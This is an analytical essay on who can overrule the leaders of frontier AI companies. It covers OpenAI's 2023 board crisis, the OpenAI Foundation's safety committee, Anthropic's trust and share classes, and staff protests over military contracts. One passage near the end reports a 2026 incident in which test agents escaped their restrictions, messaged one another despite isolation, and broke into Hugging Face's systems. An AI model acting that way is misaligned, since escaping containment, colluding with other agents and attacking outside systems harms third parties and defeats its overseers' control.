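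Other people signed the letter without much enthusiasm for Altman. Campbell, who dreaded ending up at Microsoft, told the jury she understood his return to be the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. By signing, she joined a threat to move to Microsoft. If many of her colleagues felt the same way, fewer of them would have moved than the letter implied. Sutskever, who had called for Altman's dismissal days earlier, also signed to save the company. "I felt like I put my life into it," he said at the trial.

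Fear of collapse and fear of losing money are hard to separate, because a collapse would have wiped out the units too. But money doesn't decide everything, and some former employees have since acted against their own financial interests. In 2025 twelve of them, including Campbell, asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. One of the twelve, Markov, told Fortune (2025) that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot if Musk won. People who get involved in a lawsuit like this are hardly typical.

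Toner also alleges that many employees were scared to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against others, and that they were told the only options were his return or the company's destruction. Sutskever's memo had a section accusing Altman of "subtle retaliation" against Murati for her criticism, but he had not spoken to another employee who had been present at the meetings it described. Campbell and Sutskever, who explained their signatures in court, gave fear of collapse as their reason, not fear of Altman. But someone who is afraid of retaliation may also be afraid to say so. Fear of retaliation may have motivated some staff, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the other motives.

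Whatever the original motives, signing became safer as more people did it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this process in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will join in. If ten employees have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first signs alone, the second follows her, and each new signature brings in the next person until all ten have signed. If the second employee's threshold is 2 instead of 1, only the first employee signs. Groups with almost the same opinions can therefore produce very different numbers of signatures.

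A job offer lowers people's thresholds, since they rely less on their colleagues for protection if they already have somewhere to go. If each positive threshold in the second group falls by one, the thresholds become 0, 1, 1, 2 and so on up to 8. The first signature now brings in two more people, and soon all ten have signed.

OpenAI staff could gauge one another's views before the letter went out because hundreds had already posted hearts on social media in support of Altman. Murati's name came first on the letter, so nobody had to go first without a senior executive's backing. Fortune (2023) reported an early count of more than 500 signatures from what it believed were 700 employees. A board that might punish ten signatories cannot dismiss 500 and still have a company. By then, refusing to sign may have been riskier than signing. Anyone who refused would have stood out if Altman returned,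 and might have been left working at an empty company if he didn't.

The growing number of signatures fits Granovetter's model, but it would look much the same if all 745 people had wanted to sign from the start and heard about the letter at different times. Either way, we can infer little from the last hundred signatures about how strongly those people felt. Signing did not oblige anyone to resign, and the board gave in before it could find out how many would.

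### The directors' own errors

The directors never gave the staff a reason to hesitate before backing Altman. Their announcement accused him of a lack of candour without giving an example, and the statement on Sunday added little. They did have examples, and Murati texted Altman that night that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. Almost nobody else at the company got the same explanation. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." That version was easy to believe because the board had told employees so little.

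The directors had not prepared Microsoft either. Toner confirmed in testimony that they had not sought input from Microsoft, other investors or customers, and had not looked at Altman's or Brockman's personnel files. Courthouse News reported that Nadella thought a director should have contacted him first, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. When he asked for reasons afterwards, he could not get a clear answer, and he suspected jealousy. He called the affair "amateur city". The lack of a good explanation made it easier for him to back Altman, though a good one might not have won him over.

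Sutskever had expected the employees not to feel strongly either way. In effect, he had put the chance of a mass walkout close to zero. He had worked at OpenAI almost from the beginning and knew the staff far better than Toner or McCauley did, so the outside directors had little reason to expect a revolt if he did not. Secrecy kept Altman from blocking the vote, but it also left the directors unable to check Sutskever's guess and without an interim chief executive who would defend the decision.

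At the trial Sutskever added "legal advice that wasn't very good" to his earlier complaints about haste and inexperience, WIRED reported. The haste is the easiest of these to criticise. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so it is unclear why the directors could not have spent another week preparing for the aftermath, unless they thought a leak was imminent.

Clumsiness was not the only reason the board lost. A polished announcement would not have changed who held the units or who could offer 770 jobs. Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter even though they knew the evidence best, since she had supplied most of it and he had written it up.

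### A threat to destroy OpenAI

Sutskever remembers Toner saying that destroying OpenAI would be consistent with its mission. If she said this and meant it, a threat to destroy the company should have done very little to sway her.

The remark is defensible as a statement about the mission, since an AI company could be so dangerous that humanity would be better off without it. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that the company would stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to success first. But Toner does not seem to have wanted the company to fall apart. Field and Lopatto report that the directors discussed making Anthropic's Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI, which she called "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". The remark may also have been a bargaining position, since people who face a threat do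 better if they seem not to mind the damage. The account of the remark comes from Sutskever's memory of a meeting two years earlier.

Even if she was sincere, the staff's threat could have worked on her, because Microsoft's offer changed what a walkout would lead to. A director might, for example, value OpenAI's work at 100 if it continues under a chief executive she trusts, 50 if the staff scatter among different companies, 40 if Altman returns under a new board, and 20 if he and his whole team carry on inside Microsoft with no nonprofit above them.

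This director loses 60 points by giving in, the difference between 100 and 40. If a walkout would scatter the staff, she loses only 50 points from it, so she should refuse even if she is certain that they will leave, because she really would prefer OpenAI's destruction to Altman's return. But if a walkout would send everyone to Microsoft, she loses 80 points from it, and she should give in once she thinks the chance of a walkout is above 75%. The numbers are invented, but the reversal only requires her to rank Altman at OpenAI below a scattered team and above Altman at Microsoft.

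On this reading, Microsoft's offer made the walkout both more likely and worse for the mission. Toner testified that the offer made the threat more credible and changed her view of the best way to pursue the mission. Campbell, on the other side of the dispute, had apparently reached the same conclusion, which helps to explain why someone worried about safety would sign a letter demanding the removal of directors who shared that worry.

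Microsoft already had much of what the team needed to continue the same work. It supplied OpenAI's computing power and had broad rights to its technology, so it would not have had to buy a licence from the board. But it would have had to absorb hundreds of people, some of them reluctant, while competitors tried to hire the best ones, and the move would surely have delayed the work by months. That delay would have been little consolation to the directors, because the researchers would still have been building frontier models outside the board's control, whether at Microsoft, Google or Musk's company.

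So the Microsoft explanation solves the puzzle, as long as Toner's preferences were roughly like those in the example. D'Angelo and McCauley may have had different preferences. The prospect of OpenAI's collapse alone could have persuaded either of them, as it did Sutskever. If one of them had changed sides, the board would have split two against two and Toner could still have helped to block Altman's return, but she would have been outvoted if both had.

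### Three counterfactuals

If the directors had published their evidence on the Friday, employees would have had something to weigh against Altman's account, and Nadella might have hesitated to promise jobs to a man accused in detail of misleading his board. In Granovetter's model, publication could have stopped the letter by making a few of the early signatories wait, even if most of the staff remained unconvinced. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk paid to testify, said that no board could accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and falsely said it did not need one. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers would prove this had happened.

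The directors could not have proved the story that weekend. Sutskever had heard it from Murati and did not know whether the model had been through a review. Publishing the memo would have exposed Murati as the main source, possibly while she was interim chief executive, and invited denials from people nobody had interviewed. The directors had better evidence on other points, such as the launch of ChatGPT without notice to the board, but employees proud of ChatGPT might not have thought this justified firing Altman. Toner did not give a long public account until May 2024, when she accused Altman of withholding information and "in some cases outright lying to the board", Fortune (2024) reported. By then he was back on the board. An earlier account would probably have given the directors more time and some support, but I am not confident it would have saved them.

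A neutral Microsoft would have made a bigger difference. If it had kept supplying computing power, honoured its contracts and hired nobody, Altman and Brockman would probably still have gone ahead with a new company, but they would have had to raise money, find computing power and rebuild models they had no rights to. Employees could have followed them only by risking their units. Some would have gone, others would have joined Google or Meta, and quite a few might have waited to see how Shear did. That is close to the scattered outcome in the example above, in which a determined director should hold out.

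Even so, the directors had wavered on Saturday, before Microsoft had announced anything, so they might have given in regardless. It would also have been hard for Microsoft to stay neutral, because it had built products on OpenAI's models and did not want to lose the team to a competitor. The board might have kept Microsoft neutral for a few days by calling Nadella before the dismissal and explaining it properly. This makes it especially hard to tell how much the board lost because of its own errors and how much because of Microsoft's power.

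The effect of a completed tender offer is harder to predict. Employees who had already cashed out some of their units would have had less reason to rush Altman back to rescue a sale, but most would still have held units. If Sacra's engineer had sold a quarter of her $8 million, she would have had $2 million in cash before tax and $6 million that still depended on the company's future. The cash would also have made it easier for her to quit, so after a completed sale, fewer employees might have threatened to quit, but the threat could have been more believable. On balance, the sale would probably have helped the board a little, mainly because the people who had signed for the money would have felt less urgency.

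### How far one case generalises

The events of November 2023 show that a board with clear formal authority over a frontier developer can lose to people with none, but one case cannot show how often this would happen. The causes came within about three days of one another. The board was small and divided, the chief executive was unusually popular, a sale of employees' units was pending, and an investor was able to hire the entire company. If any one of these conditions had been absent, the result might have been different. The case is also weak evidence about what happens when a board dismisses a chief executive for something the staff already know about and dislike.

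The employees who signed the letter used their power to restore a chief executive and to remove directors who had objected, among other things, to how he handled safety reviews, so the letter does not prove that employees can make a frontier developer more careful. Some signatories cared a great deal about safety and thought this was the least bad option, but the board's new members, in Campbell's view, lacked the kind of safety experience their predecessors had.

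The staff also had help that few protesters get. Altman knew about their letter before it went out, his chief technology officer signed it first, and another company was ready to employ them all. Employees trying to stop a release that their chief executive wanted would probably have none of this help, and success might lower the value of their units instead of protecting it.

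## Which boards can overrule a chief executive today?

Almost any board has the legal right to overrule its chief executive, but OpenAI's board lost to its chief executive in 2023 despite having that right. OpenAI and Anthropic now each have a second body responsible for holding the company to its mission when that conflicts with making a profit. OpenAI has the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the for-profit company OpenAI Group. Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees, who may not directly hold company stock. The two bodies have quite different powers.

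| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes directors? | The Foundation's board appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them | The trust elects and removes a majority; the founders hold 50.1% of the vote on the rest |
| Who can halt a release? | Management, the Group's board and the Foundation's safety committee | Management and the board; the trustees only through the directors they choose |
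| What do the overseers learn? | The safety committee's chair can attend the Group's board meetings and gets the same information as its directors | The trustees get advance notice of certain major actions |
| Who can change the rules? | Mainly the Foundation's board, which must warn California before the biggest changes | Founders and employees acting together, on one reading of the company's filing |
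| Has anyone used the power? | The safety committee formally asked for two delays | There is no public case of the trust overruling management |

### How OpenAI's nonprofit kept control

In December 2024, OpenAI's managers proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would own shares in it but no longer control it. Two state attorneys general were an obstacle to the plan because either could have sued to protect the nonprofit's charitable assets. They were Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters.

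In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to intervene. Former employees also opposed the plan. Twelve asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit, arguing that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission, and some signed an open letter to both attorneys general from Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring. On 5 May OpenAI dropped the plan and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. But ten days later, in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers still complained of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

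The attorneys general probably had the most influence, since they were reviewing the deal and could go to court to stop it. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) credits them with prompting the change. A government office has reason to credit itself, but OpenAI's own announcement also mentioned its talks with both offices. The former employees no longer had work to withhold, but they could offer inside knowledge to officials with power over the deal.

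OpenAI completed a revised restructuring in October 2025. The Foundation received about 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake then worth $130 billion, as CalMatters reported in *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

The Foundation's control comes from a special class of stock and does not depend on the size of that stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* with OpenAI (2025), this stock gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. The Foundation can also remove them, but the memorandum does not call this power "sole", so somebody else might also be able to remove them. Only the Foundation can decide to give up the stock. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change the company's mission, sell the company or, with some exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors.

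In principle, the Foundation could replace the whole board of OpenAI Group, and the new board could dismiss Altman the same day. In practice, the Foundation's directors would have to remove themselves from the Group's board. As of September 2026, all of them except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, sat on both boards, according to an update from Not For Private Gain (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that OpenAI had promised Delaware that within a year at least two Foundation directors would not sit on the Group's board. About a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not named the second. It had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and each runs a company that is a big enough customer to feature on OpenAI's website.

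Critics doubt that such a board will ever oppose management. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, argues that Altman selected the current directors himself (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). This is too strong for the whole board, since D'Angelo had voted to dismiss Altman, but Altman did have a large say in choosing the 2023 board. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit did try to in 2023, but most of the directors who tried have since left.

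### The safety committee and the attorneys general

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee is a more promising check than the Foundation's power over appointments. The committee oversees how OpenAI Group develops and releases models. If it thinks a model is too risky, it can demand changes or halt the release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI agreed to write the committee's right of approval into a contract between the Foundation and the company, and to send California a copy.

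Kolter chairs the committee, and the chair cannot be a director of OpenAI Group. But he can attend all meetings of the Group's board and its committees. He receives everything the Group's directors regularly receive, and anything else they are given about AI safety.

The memorandum also requires the Group's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, without the usual balancing against shareholders' interests. The Foundation is itself a large shareholder, with a stake worth close to $200 billion by September 2026. If halting a release took 1% off the company's value, the Foundation would have about $2 billion less for its charitable work. Under the ordinary rule, a well-meaning director could treat that loss as a reason to approve the release.

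OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. One question in Not For Private Gain is whether the committee had any say in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. If only technical tests before a release count, the directors can weigh profit in most of the decisions that interest outsiders.

The attorneys general remain involved. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or any cut in its right to appoint directors. Bonta's office can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. OpenAI must also notify the office before making any material change to the safety committee's authority. Senior managers must be available to meet officials every quarter, and the company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission.

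But California did not get a veto, so an attorney general who disliked a proposed change would have three weeks to talk OpenAI out of it or prepare to go to court. Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for looser terms should its structure hinder a stock-market listing at a good price. The memorandum allows for this, because the two sides can end it by agreement. Still, even Not For Private Gain, which considers the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, called the result "a substantial improvement" on the original plan in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

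### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Anthropic was never a nonprofit, so its founders were free to choose its structure. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that they made it a public benefit corporation but did not think that was enough, so they also gave a trust the power to elect some of its directors. The trust would elect one of five directors at first, rising in stages to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

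Anthropic kept the trust when it went public in November 2026, but it also gave its seven co-founders a powerful new share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed that October for prospective investors, describes five classes of stock:

- Class A is the stock that the public can buy. It has one vote per share.
- Class N has the same economic rights but no votes, except where the law requires them. It belongs mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google.
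- Class T is a single share that belongs to the trust. It elects and removes a majority of the directors.
- Class F is a single share that belongs to a company owned by the founders. It carries 50.1% of the vote on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors.
- Class E goes to employees other than the founders and has votes only on certain limited matters.

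The last three classes have no economic rights, so the founders' voting power has little to do with how much of Anthropic they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, and that another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. This implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, of which each founder owns about 1.4% and all seven together own about 10%. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of this equity, which would leave the seven with about 2% of Anthropic and 50.1% of the vote.

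Founder control ends if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days, because Class F then disappears. Until then, a majority of the founders must agree on how to vote it. If they cannot, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which would let the other shareholders decide.

Once Class F is gone, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Only about a third of the seats would come up for election each year, which would slow an outsider trying to take over the board.

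The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees would become the most powerful group after the founders left. Their backgrounds may disappoint people who want the trust to specialise in AI risk. In October 2026 one of the five seats was empty, and the others belonged to the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist who advises the government. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

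Anthropic's stockholders can also take away the trust's power, though outsiders have struggled to find out exactly how. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, May 2026) described a "kill switch" that allowed a supermajority of stockholders to dismiss the trustees, and noted that its full details were not public. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), loops, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, examined the certificate of incorporation in force shortly before the listing. The certificate allowed the trust's stock to be turned into ordinary shares only with the trust's consent, so loops inferred that the means of removing the trust against its will must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

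The October filing changed who could use such a power. Lichtenberg reports that the trust's authority can be amended, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If this is right, the headline on Gioino's June article, that Wall Street has a veto over Anthropic's mission, is out of date. According to the filing, ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, so the trustees have more reason to worry about the people who work at Anthropic than about those shareholders.

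### If the trustees and founders disagreed about a release

Suppose Anthropic's founders want to release a model that the trustees think is too dangerous. The trustees first have to find out about the plan. They are entitled to advance notice of certain actions, and loops gives examples such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or transferring a majority of the shares. An ordinary product launch may not qualify, so the trustees might depend on a director or a manager to tell them.

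The trustees also cannot forbid the release themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing expressly denies them authority over day-to-day management and strategy. They would have to persuade the directors they elected, who owe their duties to the company and might disagree in good faith.

If those directors agreed with the trustees, the next step would be a board vote. In early October 2026 the board had seven seats. Dario and Daniela Amodei held two, a director chosen by investors held one, and the trust was entitled to fill the other four. It had filled only three, and the fourth had been empty since a director resigned in May. A vote to stop the release could have split three against three. The rules at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so he could have approved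 the release himself. The trust could have gained a majority at any time by filling the empty seat.

If all four of the trust's seats were filled and its directors voted together, they could outvote the other three. The trustees could replace a director who changed sides, but they would need to find someone willing to start the job by blocking the company's main product. The empty seat suggests that they may not have candidates ready.

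The founders could not use Class F to remove the trust's directors. If Mowshowitz's reading is correct, they would turn to the employees and try to overrule the trust with their help. Employees with a lot of stock would have a financial reason to support a release, though some of them joined Anthropic because of its caution. The founders could also threaten to leave over the decision. That threat would be more awkward than Altman's in 2023, because they would lose Class F, and with it their control of Anthropic, if five of the seven left the holding company and nobody took them back within 90 days.

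The trustees could probably stop a release for a few weeks if they acted quickly and their directors stayed loyal. The founders would probably win a longer dispute if the staff supported them. If the staff supported the trustees, the founders would have no obvious way to remove the trustees. If the trustees wanted to release a model that the founders thought was too dangerous, the founders could decline to release it, and the trustees would have to change the management to get it released.

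At OpenAI, a chief executive in the same position would have to deal with Kolter's committee, whose contractual right of approval the company could not lawfully ignore. The Foundation would also have to warn California before reducing the committee's authority. But the memorandum only requires Kolter to have been chair when the restructuring took effect. The Foundation can replace him or the other members without notice, as long as the new chair, like Kolter, is not a director of OpenAI Group. Directors who sit on both boards could therefore leave the committee's powers unchanged and choose members less inclined to use them. Bonta's successors might well object, but they might not learn of the replacements until after the release.

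### Who can go to court?

A mission is easier to ignore if nobody can sue over it. Musk's case against OpenAI was the most serious attempt by a private person to enforce one. A federal jury found against him on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late. The trial put a great deal of evidence on the public record, but the court never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Anyone who sued today over the same events would have an even bigger problem with the deadline.

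The attorneys general are the main enforcers at OpenAI. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute over the memorandum between California and OpenAI. The nonprofits and former employees who pressed for its terms are not parties to it, so they cannot enforce it. They can only try to persuade officials to act, and those officials have other work and may be reluctant to fight one of the state's largest employers.

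The Foundation could also sue, since its 26% stake is well above the 2% that shareholders of a public benefit corporation need to do so. But nearly all the people who would approve the lawsuit would also be defendants in it.

Lawsuits by stockholders matter more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, because Anthropic has no comparable charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. Its stock-market listing made these lawsuits far easier to bring. Before the listing, stockholders needed 2% of the company to sue, which would have cost $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation KSL reported. Now $2 million worth of shares is enough. A charity or a rich individual could afford to sue if they thought Anthropic was neglecting its public purpose, and so could a hedge fund that thought Anthropic gave that purpose too much weight.

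Neither would find it easy to win, because Delaware courts rarely second-guess directors. The company can also sue to enforce the terms of the trust, as can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, but none of the parties who can sue represents the public.

### A name, a date, a number and a stop

*Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke and colleagues, proposes a way to tell real oversight from oversight that is only well described. A company that says someone can stop a dangerous decision should be able to name that person, give the date the arrangement began, provide a number outsiders can check, and point to a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has, the company should say so.

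OpenAI does fairly well here. The authority belongs to Kolter's committee rather than to Kolter alone. The Foundation's board set out the committee's powers in a document dated 15 September 2024, and OpenAI confirmed them to California in October 2025. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that nobody had pushed back.

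He also said that the committee had often asked for more information before its final review, which had delayed models as well. Rosenbacke and colleagues would probably find this more encouraging than the two formal requests. They argue that the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone needed to use a stop. OpenAI has not published that number, identified the two models, or disclosed how long the delays lasted and what the committee was worried about. Perhaps nobody pushed back because management respected the committee, or because the delays were too short to be worth an argument.

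Anthropic does worse, since none of its trustees can personally stop a release. Its board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. There is no public example of the committee halting anything, and Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's arrangement had not been tested. Outsiders therefore can't confirm the trust's power, though the lack of a test doesn't prove that it is powerless.

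Rosenbacke and colleagues add that, as far as they can see, no AI company has described anyone outside the company who can stop anything. Kolter is arguably a partial exception. He is not in OpenAI Group's management or on its board, and his committee belongs to a separate legal entity. But that entity's other directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so he is at most partly an outsider.

An incident in the summer of 2026 showed how much a safety committee can miss. AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around their restrictions, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages, and around 700 joined the attack. On 27 June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to one of the tests but advised that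 stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later.

The power to halt a release would not have helped, because the trouble came from models that OpenAI was still training and testing. The committee also has authority to oversee development, and OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation. The company has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. Kolter has a right to know whatever the Group's directors know, but that helps very little if they know nothing. Even a candid chief executive might have had little to report, because engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

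### Are such boards worth having?

The best argument for OpenAI's committee is that delaying a model is much less disruptive than dismissing a chief executive. In 2023 the directors' one major power was dismissal, and using it nearly caused most of the staff to leave. A request for two more weeks of testing does not threaten anyone's job or wipe out anyone's equity, so it gives the staff little reason to revolt. Managers can therefore believe that the committee will make such a request, and it has already done so. A director who votes for a delay can also cite her legal duty, which forbids her to consider shareholders' losses, making it harder for investors to accuse her of neglecting their interests.

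Anthropic's trustees have a clumsier power. They can elect good directors and hope they decide well, or replace them during a dispute. A right to delay a release by, say, 30 days would probably be more useful to the trustees than the right to elect another director, because they could use it without starting a fight for control of the company.

The main reason to doubt that boards can overrule a chief executive is that they lack independent information. Part-time directors cannot inspect a frontier model, so they depend on reports from the people whose work they are supposed to question. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to give away its money. This is partly the Foundation's own fault. OpenAI Group has to supply, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources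 that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The Foundation could ask for 20 engineers, for example, but they would still be the company's employees and might hesitate to embarrass managers they would later go back to.

Fried and Reiter argue that people in the trustees' position may do too much, since nobody can hold them to account and their mission is vague. Most critics worry instead that they will do too little, because the company needs investors' money and the staff want their equity to grow, a risk Fried and Reiter also accept. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company, which Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to give independent directors, who chose their own successors, the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would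 not renew the licence of its Israeli licensee. Boycotts of Unilever followed, and several American states sold their holdings in it. In 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls.

Fried and Reiter put OpenAI's 2023 board in the same category, because it endangered the investors and ended with Altman back in charge and most of his critics gone. They think a kill switch like Anthropic's makes trustees more careful but weaker. Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers. Two failures are also a small sample, and both began with a dramatic public act, so the paper offers less reason to fear a committee that quietly asks for more tests.

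Their last argument, which is harder to answer, is that if only one or two companies have such guardians, competitors will "rush to seize profitable opportunities" that those companies give up. If a committee blocks a dangerous product, another company may simply release it instead. This applies less to accidents like the one at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's own unreleased models did the damage and a committee could have prevented it by stopping the tests in June.

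## When have employees acting together changed a company's decision?

Staff at the companies that now build frontier AI have clearly won two collective disputes with the people in charge, one in 2018 and one in 2023. The first was a protest at Google against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The second was over Altman's dismissal in November 2023. Employees of Google and OpenAI tried to influence their companies' military work in 2026, with much less success. That July, more than 1,100 people from rival companies signed a letter about the pace of AI development. Its effect is harder to judge because some of their bosses signed it too.

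### Project Maven

In April 2018, Google employees wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demanding that the company cancel its Maven contract and promise never to build technology for war. Press reports at the time put the number of signatures at up to 4,000, nearly 5% of Google's roughly 85,000 employees. The signatories did not collectively threaten to quit, but about a dozen people resigned over the contract. In June, Diane Greene, then Google's cloud chief, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Within days, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance.

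Nusca (2026), in *Gird your loins, Musk v. Altman got its jury*, credits employees with getting Google out of Project Maven. That seems the best explanation, since managers had defended the contract and much of the bad publicity came from the protest itself. Giving in also cost Google little. Press reports valued the contract at about $9 million, although managers had hoped it would lead to far more work. Google still finished the work it had agreed to do and remained free to take other military contracts.

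Google dropped the limits on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, less than seven years after adopting them. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* treats their removal as part of a longer effort by management to be able to accept such contracts. Staff had no way to stop this, because the principles were a promise that management could withdraw. The protest changed what Google did for several years, but the Pentagon carried on with Maven using other contractors, including Palantir.

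### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Officials threatened to make Anthropic cooperate by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They wanted the leaders of both companies to stand together and "continue to refuse" permission for the same two uses, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*.

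Lee (2026) counted 176 signatures from Google employees and 47 from OpenAI employees on the open letter on Friday 27 February. A day later the totals were 573 and 93, according to the blog post *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). Google had about 187,000 employees and OpenAI about 4,500, so roughly 0.3% of Google's staff and 2% of OpenAI's had signed by then.

The employees made no reported threat, and their central demand began "We hope". They planned to share information because, they wrote, the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, which "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Sharing information could help if each company would hold firm as long as it knew the other would too, but not if each wants the contract whatever the other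 does. TechRadar also reported that both companies were negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had turned down.

OpenAI signed its own military deal the same day, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. The staff had objected to surveillance and autonomous weapons, not to all military work, so the deal did not necessarily conflict with their letter. But there is no sign that the letter delayed the deal or changed its terms.

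More than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for Anthropic's two limits to apply to Google's Gemini models, The Decoder reported. Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position. In a broader statement, employees called on the leaders of Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon altogether and disclose their contracts with immigration agencies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*.

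These efforts may have influenced Google's negotiators. Nusca, citing the Washington Post, writes that by April Google had proposed contract language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without humans "in the loop". The staff had asked for those limits, but Anthropic had also made them famous, so Google's lawyers could easily have arrived at them without the letters.

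### The petition against classified work

The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses" of Google's AI. On Monday 27 April, while Google and the Pentagon were still negotiating, more than 600 Google employees urged CEO Sundar Pichai to refuse any classified military work. The signatories included over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). In total, the signatories made up about 0.3% of Google's workforce. The share of its AI researchers who signed was surely higher, but nobody seems to have published that figure.

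The petition went further than the February letter because Google could not see what the military did with its models on classified networks, which are cut off from the internet. The Next Web summarised the signatories' worry that "trust us" would be the only safeguard. If they were right, good contract language would not have solved the problem.

The employees lost almost at once. On Tuesday Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the contract to them. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that the contract allowed "any lawful government purpose". If that wording is accurate, Google accepted terms very close to what the Pentagon had wanted all along.

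The 2018 protesters had the support of a much larger share of the staff, and some of their colleagues quit. The contract they opposed was small, and Google could do without that line of business. By 2026, as Nusca notes, Google and its competitors were keener on government work, perhaps because it helped justify their enormous spending on AI. Management therefore had more to lose by giving in, and the petitioners gave it no reason to expect a walkout if it refused.

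### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Some DeepMind employees in London concluded that they needed a permanent organisation. In a vote of Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind, 98% backed asking Google to recognise both that union and Unite, Computer Weekly reported. Google told Fortune (2026) in May that "there has been no vote to unionize", referring to a ballot of the whole workforce. Recognition would have covered about 1,000 people. It is unclear how many of them already belonged to a union, so the 98% result is weak evidence of what the office as a whole wanted.

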